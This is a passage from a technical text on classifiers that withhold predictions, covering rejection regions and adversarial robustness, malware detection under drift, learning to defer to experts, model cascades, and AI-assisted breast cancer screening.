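The right-hand side is the width of the rejection region, and the same limit applies to changes from positive to negative. The width is 0.6/2.154 = 0.279 in the example, and it was 0.245 for the vertebral column classifier. Without a rejection region, even a very small change could reverse the prediction for an input near the hyperplane.

The guarantee is stronger if the attacker can alter only some of the features, because ‖w‖ then needs to include only those features' weights. An attacker who can change only the first feature, whose weight is −0.8, would have to move it by more than 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

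A version of the guarantee also holds for a radial basis function kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). Two inputs a distance D apart are at most √(2γ)·D apart in the transformed space. The change to the original features must therefore exceed the region's width in that space divided by √(2γ).

A rejection region does not make the accepted predictions correct. The classifier can accept an unaltered input as the wrong class, and an input that starts inside the region has to move only to the region's edge to be misclassified. Crossing the whole region requires a minimum total distance, but many tiny changes can cover it. For example, if 10,000 features each have a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, ‖w‖ is 1. Crossing a region 0.6 wide then requires a total move of more than 0.6, but changing every feature by slightly more than 0.006 is enough.

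The guarantee gives no protection against anyone who can make larger changes. The score rises at a constant rate along w, so a change in that direction longer than the minimum moves the input past the far threshold, and longer changes make the classification look more confident. Widening the rejection region raises the minimum proportionally, but it also causes more ordinary cases to be rejected.

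A familiarity test doesn't solve this problem either. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, points out that malware writers often design their software to be indistinguishable from benign software. When they succeed, the malware fits the benign class well, and a test for unusual inputs has nothing to detect.

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself by training it on deliberately altered inputs. According to research reviewed in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), this makes linear models more robust but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Other researchers have built rules for rejecting manipulated images. One approach looks for anomalies in several layers of a neural network, so it can't be applied to a linear classifier, which has no such layers.

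An attacker may also want inputs to be rejected. Moving an accepted positive input into the rejection region takes a change of (f(x) − t+)/‖w‖, which can be arbitrarily small, and an attacker who creates new inputs can place them there from the start. Enough of these inputs would occupy all the reviewers' time, so other rejected cases would wait or pass through without review. A wider region strengthens the guarantee against reversed predictions, but it also makes this kind of attack easier.

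### Quarantining suspicious apps

Malware detectors face both drift and deliberate evasion, because malware writers keep changing their software to escape them. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) introduced *Transcend*, a system that identifies predictions an ageing classifier is likely to get wrong. A security team can quarantine the affected apps until an analyst examines them.

Transcend compares each new app with known apps of the class that the classifier predicts. For a linear support vector classifier, the new app's p-value is the share of those known apps that are no farther from the hyperplane than the new app. If 20 of 100 known benign apps are no farther away, the p-value is 0.20. The system rejects a prediction if the p-value is below a threshold, which differs between the two classes.

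The p-value rises with distance from the hyperplane, so this amounts to setting an upper and a lower score threshold, as with conformal prediction. The system still accepts an unfamiliar app if it lies far from the hyperplane.

P-values can reveal unfamiliar inputs when they are calculated with a different measure. Jordaney also trained a tree-based classifier on seven families of Windows malware and tested it on an eighth. Samples from the eighth family had p-values close to zero for all seven known families, because the measure depended on how strongly the trees supported each family.

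Jordaney's thesis gives the full results for Android apps. The training data were 123,435 benign and 5,560 malicious apps collected from 2010 to 2012, and the test used 9,000 apps from a second collection that ran to 2014. Without rejection, the classifier detected only 1,610 of 4,500 malicious apps, or 36%. With rejection, the results were:

| | Malicious apps | Benign apps |
| --- | --- | --- |
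| Accepted as malicious | 1,610 | 2 |
| Accepted as benign | 504 | 4,257 |
| Rejected | 2,386 | 241 |

The classifier now detected 76% of the malicious apps it did not reject. The percentage rose only because the classifier rejected 2,386 malicious apps it had previously missed, so they were no longer counted. It detected no additional malware and still labeled 504 malicious apps as benign.

The classifier would have called every rejected app benign, and 91% of those predictions would have been wrong. Labelling all the rejected apps malicious would have produced an overall error rate of 8.3% with no rejections, compared with 7.9% on the accepted apps when 29% were rejected. But half the apps in this test were malicious. If only one in ten were, the same rejection rates for malicious and benign apps would put about 53 malicious and 48 benign apps per 1,000 in quarantine, and this almost even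 mixture would need review.

The quarantined apps can also improve the classifier. Jordaney added all 2,627 to the training data with their correct labels and tested the new classifier on another 9,000 apps. It detected 94% of the malicious ones and raised false alarms on 2% of the benign ones. The experiment does not show how much labelling 2,627 randomly chosen apps would have helped.

### Five years of Android apps

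In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) criticised the 2017 test for joining two separate collections of apps, which created a sudden change that was easier to detect than natural drift. The original method was also impractical on large datasets because it trained one classifier for every training app, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data.

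The Transcendent system offers three versions that require less computation. One calculates p-values from a single held-out set. Another pools the p-values from ten-fold cross-validation. The third keeps the ten resulting classifiers and accepts a prediction only if a majority of them support it.

They used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from 2014 to 2018, trained a linear support vector classifier on the first year and tested it on each of the following 48 months. A random search chose the class thresholds that gave the highest F-measure on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. These are the F-measures over the whole test period:

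| Version | No rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps | Accepted apps, thresholds on probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One held-out set | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 | 0.388 |
| Ten parts, pooled | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.531 |
| Ten classifiers, majority vote | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 | 0.532 |

The F-measures of zero for rejected predictions mean that the classifier would have detected none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues interpret them as proof that every rejected prediction would have been wrong. But correct predictions of benign apps do not affect the F-measure, so the system may have quarantined many harmless apps that the classifier had labeled correctly.

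The advantage over probabilities also needs a different explanation from theirs, which is that p-values provide better statistical support. If the probabilities come from an order-preserving curve like Platt's, suitable probability thresholds could have rejected the same apps in the first two versions. The difference would then have to come from where the search placed the thresholds, or from how the conversion to probabilities changed the predictions. This argument doesn't apply to the majority vote, because combining ten classifiers can change the ranking.

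Barbero and colleagues also tested an earlier method that uses conformal prediction to reject cases. On the Android data, its F-measure was about the same for accepted and rejected apps. The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which drift violates.

The 15% limit corresponded to about 20 rejected apps a day, but the actual number averaged 26 as the classifier aged. Barbero and colleagues compare this with an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. An attacker could use up the remaining capacity by submitting 54 borderline apps a day. The comparison also understates the workload, because the dataset contains only about 140 apps a day, whereas Kaspersky, a security company, found 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025, more than 2,200 a day.

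Barbero and colleagues instead minimised rejections while requiring an F-measure of at least 0.8 on the calibration data. Fewer than 10% of apps then went into quarantine throughout the test, but drift lowered the F-measure on accepted apps over time.

### Malware detection after 2021

Results on more recent data are less favourable. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested rejection on Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about one in ten of them malicious. Every month, they updated each classifier with 400 newly labelled apps and reset its rejection threshold, using unlabelled scores from the previous six months to aim for 400 rejections.

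| Classifier and measure of doubt | F-measure without rejection | F-measure on accepted apps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear support vector classifier, distance | 30.4% | 23.1% |
| Same type, p-values from one held-out set | 31.5% | 37.5% |
| Same type, p-values from five classifiers | 32.2% | 38.2% |
| Support vector classifier hardened against manipulation, distance | 26.8% | 22.5% |

Rejecting the apps nearest the hyperplane lowered the F-measure. This can happen even when rejection removes errors efficiently. In a hypothetical month with 1,000 apps, a classifier detects 40 of 100 malicious apps and raises 20 false alarms, for an F-measure of 50%. It then rejects 100 apps: 15 detected malicious ones, 10 missed ones, 10 false alarms and 65 correctly classified benign ones. The error rate falls from 8% to 6.7%, but the F-measure falls to 45% because rejection also removes 15 of the 40 detections.

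Something similar probably happened here. The 400 apps nearest the hyperplane made up 11.7% of an average month's arrivals and accounted for 29.7% of the errors. Rejecting them would reduce the error rate among accepted apps by about a fifth, but the other 70% of errors would remain. None of the 16 measures of doubt in the study captured more than 31% of the errors in this way.

The p-values in the second row do better because the system calculates them separately for each predicted class, which has little to do with novelty. A single p-value threshold therefore produces a different score threshold for each class, whereas a single distance threshold produces a band centred on the hyperplane. The result is evidence for separate thresholds, but the comparison does not isolate their effect because the two systems also chose different apps for labelling each month.

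The hardened classifier was less accurate than the ordinary one, and its F-measure fell fastest, by 1.6 percentage points a month. This fits the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, although one classifier is weak evidence for it.

One method in the study measures how far an app lies from the centre of its nearest class, assuming that errors occur among unusual apps. It performed badly, as the 1% of apps that looked most typical had an error rate of 16.8%, about twice the average. Malware that resembles benign software would produce this pattern, as would benign software that has come to resemble malware.

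Learning to reject during training did not solve the problem either. *DRMD* (2025) describes a detector that treats rejection as a third action beside the two classes and learns when to use it from rewards and penalties. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, it had the highest F-measure without rejection (43.5%), but rejection raised this only to 43.6%. It was wrong on 13% of the 1% of predictions it was most confident about.

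Monthly resetting also did not keep the analysts' workload on target. The ordinary support vector classifier rejected 10.1% of apps on average instead of 11.7%, and the shortfall grew over time. Other methods rejected up to 23.6%.

Accuracy declined much less on an older dataset and not at all on two others, so drift does not always reduce it. But a classifier's confidence can become unreliable even while its accuracy is stable. On one of the older datasets, a neural network's F-measure rose by 1.8 points a month while its confidence became worse than chance at separating errors from correct predictions. A security team has to label some of the apps it accepts, including those with the most confident predictions, to notice such a reversal.

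## When to hand a case to a second model or an expert

Withholding a prediction improves the outcome only if whoever takes the case does better with it than the classifier would have. A fixed rejection cost doesn't account for this, because it is the same for every withheld prediction. Deferral sends the case to a particular model or person, and its cost includes that recipient's mistakes. In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues give a rejection a constant cost c, and a deferral a cost of c plus the cost of an error if the expert is wrong.

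### The deferral rule

Let a(x) be the chance that the classifier is right about a case with features x, and e(x) the chance that the recipient is right. Asking the recipient costs c, as a fraction of the cost of one error. Keeping the case then has an expected cost of 1 − a(x), and handing it over has an expected cost of 1 − e(x) + c. Handing over is cheaper when

e(x) − a(x) > c

A classifier should hand over a case when the recipient's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of asking. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that no other rule based on the features has a lower expected cost.

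Distance from the hyperplane does not appear in the rule, and it can point the wrong way:

| Case | Classifier right | Expert right | Gain from asking | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near the hyperplane | 60% | 55% | −5 points | keep |
| Far from the hyperplane | 90% | 99% | 9 points | hand over if asking costs less than 0.09 |

The first situation can arise when the classes overlap and the expert has only the same measurements as the classifier. The second can arise when the expert sees something that the features leave out, such as a fracture on the original X-ray. With 100 cases of each kind, the classifier alone makes 50 errors. If each handover counts as 0.04 of an error, using a distance threshold to hand over the near cases raises the total to 59, while handing over the far cases lowers it to 45.

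If the second model or expert is equally likely to be right on every case, deferral is equivalent to rejection at a fixed cost. For example, if an error has a cost of 1, and an expert is right 95% of the time and costs 0.05 to consult, each handover has an expected cost of 0.10, and Chow's rule applies with that rejection cost.

Comparing accuracies is correct only when all errors are equally serious. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to compare expected losses. Suppose again that a false negative carries a loss of 5 and a false positive a loss of 1, and that a patient has a 12% chance of being ill. Predicting "healthy" has an expected loss of 0.12 · 5 = 0.60. A specialist who recognises 90% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones has an expected loss of 0.12 · 0.1 · 5 + 0.88 · 0.2 = 0.24. Consulting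 the specialist is therefore worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 0.36, even though the specialist is right about 81% of such patients and the classifier about 88%.

### When a distance threshold is enough

A distance threshold hands over the right cases if the recipient is equally good on all cases and distance ranks cases by the classifier's chance of error. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the recipient need not be equally good on all cases, as long as its advantage is largest where the classifier is least reliable. For example, if the classifier is right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time in three groups of cases and the recipient 75%, 88% and 97%, the recipient's advantage shrinks from 15 points to 8 to 2. Although the recipient also does worse on the harder cases, a threshold on the classifier's confidence still hands over the right ones first.

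Separate thresholds for the two classes can handle the simple case where the expert's accuracy depends on which class the classifier predicts. Suppose the expert is right on about 95% of predicted positives and 85% of predicted negatives, and consulting the expert adds 0.05 to the expected loss. The classifier should then keep positive predictions that are at least 90% certain and negative ones that are at least 80% certain. With the constants used earlier for Platt's curve, the score thresholds are 1.10 and −0.69.

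Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which a model's confidence is a poor guide to when to hand over a case. The second model may be a specialist that is good at only some cases, the data may have changed since training in ways that affect the two models differently, or the labels may be too noisy for anyone to predict.

The last of these separates deferral from rejection most clearly. In the earlier one-feature example, a fixed rejection cost of 0.2 meant rejecting the far cases, whose labels matched their side only 70% of the time. But if the mismatches are random, an expert will also agree with the labels at most 70% of the time, and handing the cases over buys nothing. (An expert who knows the true class when the label is wrong is better than this measurement suggests.)

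### The break-even accuracy

Handing over cases changes the outcome only for those cases, so if asking is free, the recipient must be right more often on them than the classifier would have been. Readers can calculate the classifier's accuracy on rejected cases from published results, because its overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on accepted and rejected cases.

For the vertebral column data, the accuracies and rejection rate that Rocha Filho and colleagues print imply an accuracy on rejected patients of

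(76.34 − 0.5208 · 89.65) / 0.4792 = 62%

However, the printed rejection rate seems to cover the training patients rather than the test patients. The band rejected 139 people in the whole dataset. If 47.92% is the rate for the 217 training patients, the band rejected 104 of them and 35 of the 93 test patients. The classifier would then have accepted 58 test patients and classified 52 of them correctly, which matches the printed 89.65%. It classified 71 test patients correctly overall, so it would have been correct on 19 of the 35 it rejected, which gives a break-even accuracy of 54%.

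The same reading reproduces the printed accuracies on three other datasets:

| Dataset | Rejected test cases | Classifier right on them | Break-even | Cost per case, with rejections at 0.24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertebral column | 35 of 93 | 19 | 54% | 0.155 |
| Diabetes | 154 of 231 | 106 | 69% | 0.186 |
| Sonar | 14 of 63 | 8 | 57% | 0.212 |
| Breast cancer | 9 of 171 | 7 | 78% | 0.024 |

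(The last column corrects the costs calculated earlier from the printed rejection rates.)

A specialist only has to be right about more than 54% of the rejected patients to make fewer errors on them than the classifier. If consulting the specialist about a patient costs as much as 0.24 of an error, the specialist must be right about more than 78% to justify that cost. Suppose the specialist is right about 95% of patients of every kind. The classifier alone makes 22 errors on the 93 test patients. Referring the 35 rejected patients leaves about 8 errors and adds 8.4 for the specialist's time, for a total of about 16. Referring all 93 would leave fewer than 5 errors, but the total including the specialist's time would be 27.

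These break-even figures are rough. The classifier was correct on 19 of 35 such patients, so its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. The figures are also averages, so a specialist can beat the break-even figure across the whole band and still do worse than the classifier in part of it.

If the break-even accuracy is below 50%, as it is on Fernandes and Rocha's banknote data (38%), the designer should move the cut-off before handing cases to a second model or an expert.

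### Cascades

A cascade is a sequence of models ordered by increasing computing time. The first model scores every case and classifies those for which its confidence is high enough. The rest go to the second model, which may pass some of them to a third, and the last model classifies every case it receives. If the first model takes one unit of computing time per case, the second takes 20, and 15% of cases go to the second, the average is four units per case. A linear support vector classifier suits the first position because its score takes little time to compute.

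A good second model is right where the first is wrong, and its overall accuracy says little about that. Suppose a second model also classifies the ten invented cases from the first section:

| Cases | First model | Second model | Effect of handing over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, G, H, I | right | right | none |
| C, F | wrong | right | one error fewer each |
| D, J | right | wrong | one error more each |
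| E | wrong | wrong | none |

Both models are right about seven cases out of ten. Handing over only C and F would leave one error. If the second model had been wrong about C, E and F as well, no handover could have helped.

Using a second model also changes the choice of band. Thresholds of −0.3 and 1 looked best earlier because they left no errors among the accepted cases. With this second model, they hand over C, D, E and F and leave two errors, D and E. The band from −0.3 to 0.3 also leaves two errors but hands over half as many cases, only E and F.

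Jitkrittum and colleagues compared rules for deciding when one image classifier should pass a picture to another. The first classifier was a small network trained on all the classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The second was a larger network trained on every picture in the 119 dog classes and a varying share of the pictures in the other classes. When that share was 100%, a rule based on both models' confidence did little better than one based only on the first's. At 4% and 2%, it did a good deal better, because the simpler rule kept sending pictures of other things to the second model, which was trained mostly on dogs.

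The damage can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose 120 of 1,000 pictures show dogs. The first model correctly classifies 70% of the dog pictures and 70% of the others, while the specialist correctly classifies 85% of the dog pictures and 10% of the others. Suppose also that the 120 pictures on which the first model is least confident include 14 of dogs, and that the first model would classify 42 of those 120 correctly. The specialist would classify only about 22 of them correctly, so handing them over would add about 20 errors. Handing over the 120 dog pictures instead would remove 18 errors.

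A cascade is meant to avoid running the second model on every case, but the second model's confidence is only available after running it. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small model, g(x), to predict the second model's advantage over the first. On held-out data, each case gets a target of +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. g(x) learns to predict this target, and a case goes to the second model if g(x) exceeds the penalty for using that model. In the table above, C and F have targets of +1, and D and J have −1.

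Their function used only the first model's output probabilities, one for each class. A two-class support vector classifier has a single score, so a function of that score cannot separate two cases with equal scores. It would need the original features, and many cases, since only disagreements are informative. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of 300 held-out cases, only 30 targets are nonzero. Even in the dog experiment, a network with two small hidden layers overfitted when the specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, which made the specialist's advantage harder to predict.

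One can also train the second model to suit the first. In *Learning To Help*, Wu and Sarwate (2024) train a server's classifier to support an old device whose own classifier cannot change, together with the rule that decides when the device should send it a case. In theory, the best server classifier is the most accurate one. In their tests on pairs of image classes, though, training the classifier and the rule together mostly gave higher accuracy than training only the rule, for the same number of passes through the data.

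### Support vector classifiers trained for human assistance

With a person as the recipient, the classifier itself can also adapt. De, Okati and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Human Assistance*, train a support vector classifier on the understanding that people will decide some of the cases. They choose a set S of at most n training cases for the people and fit the hyperplane to the rest. Both choices together minimise

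Σ over kept cases of (λ‖w‖² + max(0, 1 − y·f(x))) + Σ over cases in S of max(0, 1 − y·h(x))

where h(x) is the human's own score for the case and λ sets the preference for a wide margin. Using the hinge loss for both makes the human's errors comparable with the classifier's.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so De and colleagues build it one case at a time:

1. Start with every training case assigned to the classifier.
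2. For each case, calculate how much the classifier's training loss would fall if a person took the case and the classifier trained again without it.
3. Subtract the person's loss on that case.
4. Hand over the case with the largest net gain, provided the gain is positive.
5. Repeat until n cases have gone to people or no gain remains.

The procedure can offer a guarantee because in early rounds it gives less weight to the fall in the classifier's loss. The guarantee depends on a number γ between 0 and 1, which measures how closely the gains follow a pattern of diminishing returns. The procedure secures at least a share 1 − e^(−γ) of the best set's reduction in classifier loss, minus the human loss on that set. The share is 63% when γ is 1 and 1% when γ is 0.01. For classifiers with an intercept, the proven lower limit on γ is inversely proportional to the number of training cases, so the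 guarantee is weak for large datasets. The procedure is also slow. Choosing 85 of 423 training cases takes more than 30,000 training runs, although a randomised version needs far fewer.

De and colleagues tested their classifier on three collections of 373 to 705 eye images, each graded for disease by one doctor. They simulated human scores by adding random error to the doctor's grades, which gave human error rates of 14% to 20%. With up to 20% of cases going to people, their classifier outperformed, at most handover rates, an ordinary support vector classifier that handed over the cases nearest its hyperplane. It also did better than either the simulated people or the automatic classifier working alone. When they made the simulated people less accurate on the largest collection, handing over cases stopped helping.

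De and colleagues trained a logistic regression to decide which new images to hand over, and its only input was the absolute score. In effect, their method also used a distance threshold, so the improvement must have come mainly from the position of the hyperplane. This is some of the better evidence for Fumera and Roli's argument that training should take rejection into account. However, the doctors' scores were simulated, and random errors around a recorded grade need not fall on the images that real doctors find difficult.

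### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "ask the expert" as one more class. Their model has an output for each ordinary class and one for deferral, and the outputs add up to 1. The training loss for a case with true class y is

−log(output for y) − log(output for deferral), if the expert was right

−log(output for y), if the expert was wrong

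With enough data and a flexible model, each class output approaches the probability of that class divided by 1 + e(x), and the deferral output approaches e(x)/(1 + e(x)). Choosing the largest output is then the best decision if asking the expert carries no penalty. For the near case in the first table, the outputs are 0.39 and 0.26 for the two classes and 0.35 for deferral, so the model classifies the case. For the far case, they are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, so the case goes to the expert.

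Training the classifier and the handover rule together matters most when the classifier is simple. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of cases, with an expert who knew the best linear boundary for one of them. A linear model trained on all the cases compromises between the groups, but leaving out the cases the expert gets right lets it fit the other group more closely. Over 200 trials with 1,000 training cases each, this raised the accuracy of the whole system by 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1) compared with training the classifier separately and then comparing its confidence with the expert's. Joint training did no better than the separate approach unless it left those cases out or reduced their weight to less than half.

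Joint training helped less when a flexible neural network had plenty of data. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who knew some of the ten classes perfectly and guessed at the others, it gained 1 percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images, the gain was nearly 8 points, from 62.3% to 70.1%. A linear support vector classifier trained on a few hundred patients resembles the cases where joint training helped most.

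A system that hands cases to a fair expert can still be unfair. In a test on 24,783 tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap between how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but it rose to 0.45 when the system compared the two models' confidence to decide who should answer.

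### Leaving the trained classifier untouched

Many designers already have a classifier they want to keep. They can use a two-stage method, which learns only when to hand cases over. For a support vector classifier, the simplest version converts the score into a class probability, which gives a(x), and trains a second model on the expert's past answers to predict e(x). The deferral rule then needs no further training.

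Narasimhan and colleagues recommend this separation for another reason. When consulting the expert carries a penalty c, Mozannar and Sontag's loss can degrade the classifier, because c enters the training targets for the ordinary classes. If the expert is always wrong, the output for a class with probability p becomes (p + c)/(1 + L·c), where L is the number of classes. With two classes and a penalty of 0.24, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.77 and 0.23, which is harmless. With 100 classes and the same penalty, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.046 and a probability near zero becomes 0.010, and a model trained on limited data can easily confuse the two. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore train with a penalty of zero and add the penalty afterwards, either in the deferral rule or by training only the part that decides when to consult the expert. With the first option, a hospital whose specialists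 become busier only has to change c.

Evidence suggests that a learned second stage can help even when nobody models the recipient of the rejected cases. In *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2024) used 2,000 human-labelled examples to train a separate function to decide which outputs to reject from a language model that rewrites sentences so that they make sense out of context. At half the original error rate, this function accepted about 25% more cases than thresholds on the model's own scores did. In *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) found on three image collections that their two-stage method consistently outperformed leading methods that learn rejection as an extra class, while their joint method only matched them. This seems to conflict with the gains from joint training described above, but Mao and colleagues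 used a fixed rejection cost, so their classifier had no expert's strengths to adapt to.

Soen and colleagues' 2026 method also keeps the classifier fixed, and changing the handover rate requires no retraining. The method reweights the data towards cases with a low expected loss, separately for the classifier and the expert, and hands over a case when the classifier's weight is small compared with the expert's. In one version, each weight is proportional to exp(−expected loss/γ), where γ controls how strongly the weights favour easy cases. With γ = 0.1, the ratio of the classifier's weight to the expert's is exp(0.05/0.1) = 1.65 for the near case in the first table and exp(−0.09/0.1) = 0.41 for the far one, apart from a constant shared by all cases. The far case therefore goes to the expert first, as the deferral rule requires. Soen and colleagues report that the method they built on this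 idea performs about as well as the alternatives and is more robust to corrupted data.

### Several experts and limited budgets

With several possible recipients, the rule is to choose the one with the lowest sum of error probability and price. The classifier counts as a recipient with a price of zero. Suppose a junior doctor costs 0.05 to ask and a senior one 0.24:

| Case | Classifier | Junior doctor | Senior doctor | Choice |
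| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First patient: chance of being right | 70% | 80% | 95% | |
| First patient: expected cost | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | junior |
| Second patient: chance of being right | 55% | 60% | 95% | |
| Second patient: expected cost | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.29 | senior |

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extends Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers both joint training and a two-stage version in which the trained classifier becomes one of the experts.

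Learning the rule can be expensive because the usual methods need every expert's answer to every training case, which means 30,000 answers for 10,000 cases and three experts. The procedure in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) requests at most one answer per case. It keeps a set of handover rules that still fit the answers so far. For each new case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to request an answer the more the remaining rules disagree about that expert. It gives proportionally more weight to answers that were less likely to be requested, so the estimates stay unbiased.

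In experiments, this approach matched the accuracy of the full method with fewer than 40% as many expert queries, and the reduction grew with the number of experts. If some rule in the set fits perfectly, the number of queries grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. The theory also assumes that at least one expert is right about every case, which a panel of doctors can't guarantee.

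Often the expert has answered only a small part of the data. Mozannar and Sontag tested this case with 50,000 labelled images that had no expert answers and 5,000 that did. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the expert errs, applied it to the other 50,000, and then trained the whole system. The simulated expert, based on real people's answers, was right 95.2% of the time.

| Method | System accuracy | Share handed to the expert |
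| --- | --- | --- |
| Filling in the missing information | 96.3% | 48% |
| Comparing separate confidence estimates | 95.1% | 21% |

The first method is more accurate, but it hands over 28 more images per 100 to avoid 1.2 errors. It is the better choice only if handing over an image is less than about 0.04 times as bad as an error. If it is 0.24 times as bad, the second method is clearly better.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent methods for handling missing expert answers, controlling how work is divided among experts and consulting several experts on one case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses panels of experts that change over time.

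Like the limits on rejections discussed earlier, a limit on an expert's time raises the threshold that e(x) − a(x) must exceed for a referral, so the patients with the largest difference should go to the expert first. With several experts, the threshold must be raised separately for each one who is fully booked, and some patients then go to a colleague instead of back to the classifier.

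## What human specialists do with the cases they receive

The benefit of passing a case to a specialist depends on how likely the specialist is to be right about it. Designers usually estimate this likelihood from decisions specialists made in their ordinary work, when they saw every case and had no classifier. Specialists may decide differently when they receive only the rejected cases and know that a classifier has withheld its prediction.

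The studies of support vector classifiers described so far either simulated or omitted the specialist. Experiments with real people mostly involve neural networks applied to medical images or photographs. Only the two-threshold design from these experiments, not the accuracy figures, applies to a classifier that measures distance from a hyperplane.

### Breast screening with two thresholds

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. Fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer, so in most cases the radiologists confirm that nothing is wrong.

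In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a way to reduce this work. Their neural network gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. The system reports examinations that score below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. They set the lower threshold by fixing the share of cancers the network could wrongly clear, and the upper one by fixing the share of healthy women it could wrongly flag. They then tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data.

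| Who decides | Cancers wrongly cleared / healthy women wrongly flagged, when setting thresholds | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cleared by the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Network alone | | 84.6% | 91.3% | |
| Both, with two thresholds | 5% / 1% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, with two thresholds | 3% / 2% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, with two thresholds | 1% / 5% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

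Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly classified. The network alone did worse than a radiologist on both. With the middle pair of thresholds, the network and radiologist together did better than either alone, because the network was more accurate than the radiologists on the examinations where it was confident. The other two pairs trade one kind of error for the other, as expected when each class has its own threshold.

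For the examinations between the thresholds, Leibig and colleagues used the decisions that radiologists had recorded years earlier. This assumes that radiologists would have made the same decisions if most of the easy examinations had been removed. The data also include only cancers that screening had found, so the table omits any cancer that both original readers missed.

### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of radiologists using a later version of the same software. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

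The software used the two thresholds more cautiously than the simulation had. It tagged examinations below the lower threshold as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist and showed nothing for those between the two. For examinations above the upper threshold, it showed an alert marking the suspicious area only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist could accept or dismiss the alert. Radiologists still read every examination, including the 57% tagged as normal.

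Eisemann and colleagues compared women for whom at least one radiologist had used the software with women for whom neither had. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

Much of the increase probably came from the alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the software group. The second reader might have found some of these cancers anyway. An alert is a confident prediction, so the study is better evidence for showing confident predictions at the right moment than for withholding doubtful ones. The detection rates combine all examinations, so they do not show whether radiologists became better or worse at reading those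 without a prediction.

The adjustment matters a great deal here because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some read the normal-tagged examinations with it and then switched to their old viewer for the others, because the old viewer could enlarge all four images at once and a consensus conference ran more smoothly if everyone had marked the images in the same program. This switching moved cancers out of the software group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for it by giving most weight to pairs of readers who used both viewers. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but a randomised trial would not depend on such a correction. Before the correction, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with the software and 38.4 without it.

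The study also suggests what would happen if nobody read the tagged examinations. Among 154,891 of them in the software group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Clearing these examinations automatically would have missed the 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women a needless recall. In this hypothetical calculation, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, and the recall rate was 15% lower.

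### How referral changes the mix of cases

If examinations tagged normal were cleared automatically, radiologists would see cancer more often in the examinations they read. In PRAIM's software group, 1,659 of the 1,679 cancers were in the 105,848 examinations without a normal tag. That is 15.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about two and a half times the rate of 6.4 per 1,000 in the whole group. Radiologists who read only those examinations might become more inclined to suspect cancer.

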